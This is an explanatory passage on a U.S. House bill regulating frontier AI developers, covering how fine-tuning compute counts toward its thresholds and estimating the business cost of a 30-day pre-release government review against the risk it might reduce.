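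The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, could unintentionally affect smaller companies because it counts the computing power used in a model's original training as well as in any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded open model above the bill's computing threshold might count as a frontier developer, with the same duty to publish reports and report incidents. A court could instead decide that the start-up must have used that much computing power itself. Congress could resolve the uncertainty with a one-sentence clarification in the bill.

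The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from a gradual expansion of the rules. But if a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law before the rules could cover its developer.

### The cost of a 30-day review

The 30-day government review in the June 2026 federal order is voluntary, but some proposals would require testing before release. For a developer that releases a major model every four months, a month's wait could cost far more than an audit.

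Let $r$ be the number of releases a year, $d$ the delay in months, $\Delta R$ the extra monthly revenue that each new model brings, and $m$ the profit margin on it. The yearly cost is then

$$r \times d \times \Delta R \times m$$

Take a developer with $12 billion in yearly revenue, or $1 billion a month. If each new model raises monthly revenue by 10 percent and half of that is profit, three one-month delays cost

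$$3 \times 1 \times \$100\text{m} \times 0.5 = \$150\text{ million a year}$$

That is 1.25 percent of revenue and five times the assumed cost of continuing assessment. Customers would also lose, because they would wait a month for each improvement.

The real figure could be much lower. If government testers worked while the company was running its own final tests, the review might add only ten days, and the cost would fall to $50 million. Reviewing only models with clearly greater capabilities, rather than every update, would reduce the cost further. The developer would lose fewer customers if its rivals also had to wait. But if only American companies faced the review, a foreign competitor could use the month to win customers.

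A delay would hurt a newcomer proportionately more. A laboratory that spends $500 million a year and has nothing on the market uses about $42 million of its investors' money each month. Some of that would pay for work on its next model, so the delay would not waste all of it.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm the review prevents. In the example, each month-long review costs the developer $50 million. To justify that cost alone, the review would have to reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points, which is a large effect for any test. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough. The $2.5 million compliance audit would need to reduce the chance of the $1 billion disaster by only 0.25 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much either kind of check reduces the risk.
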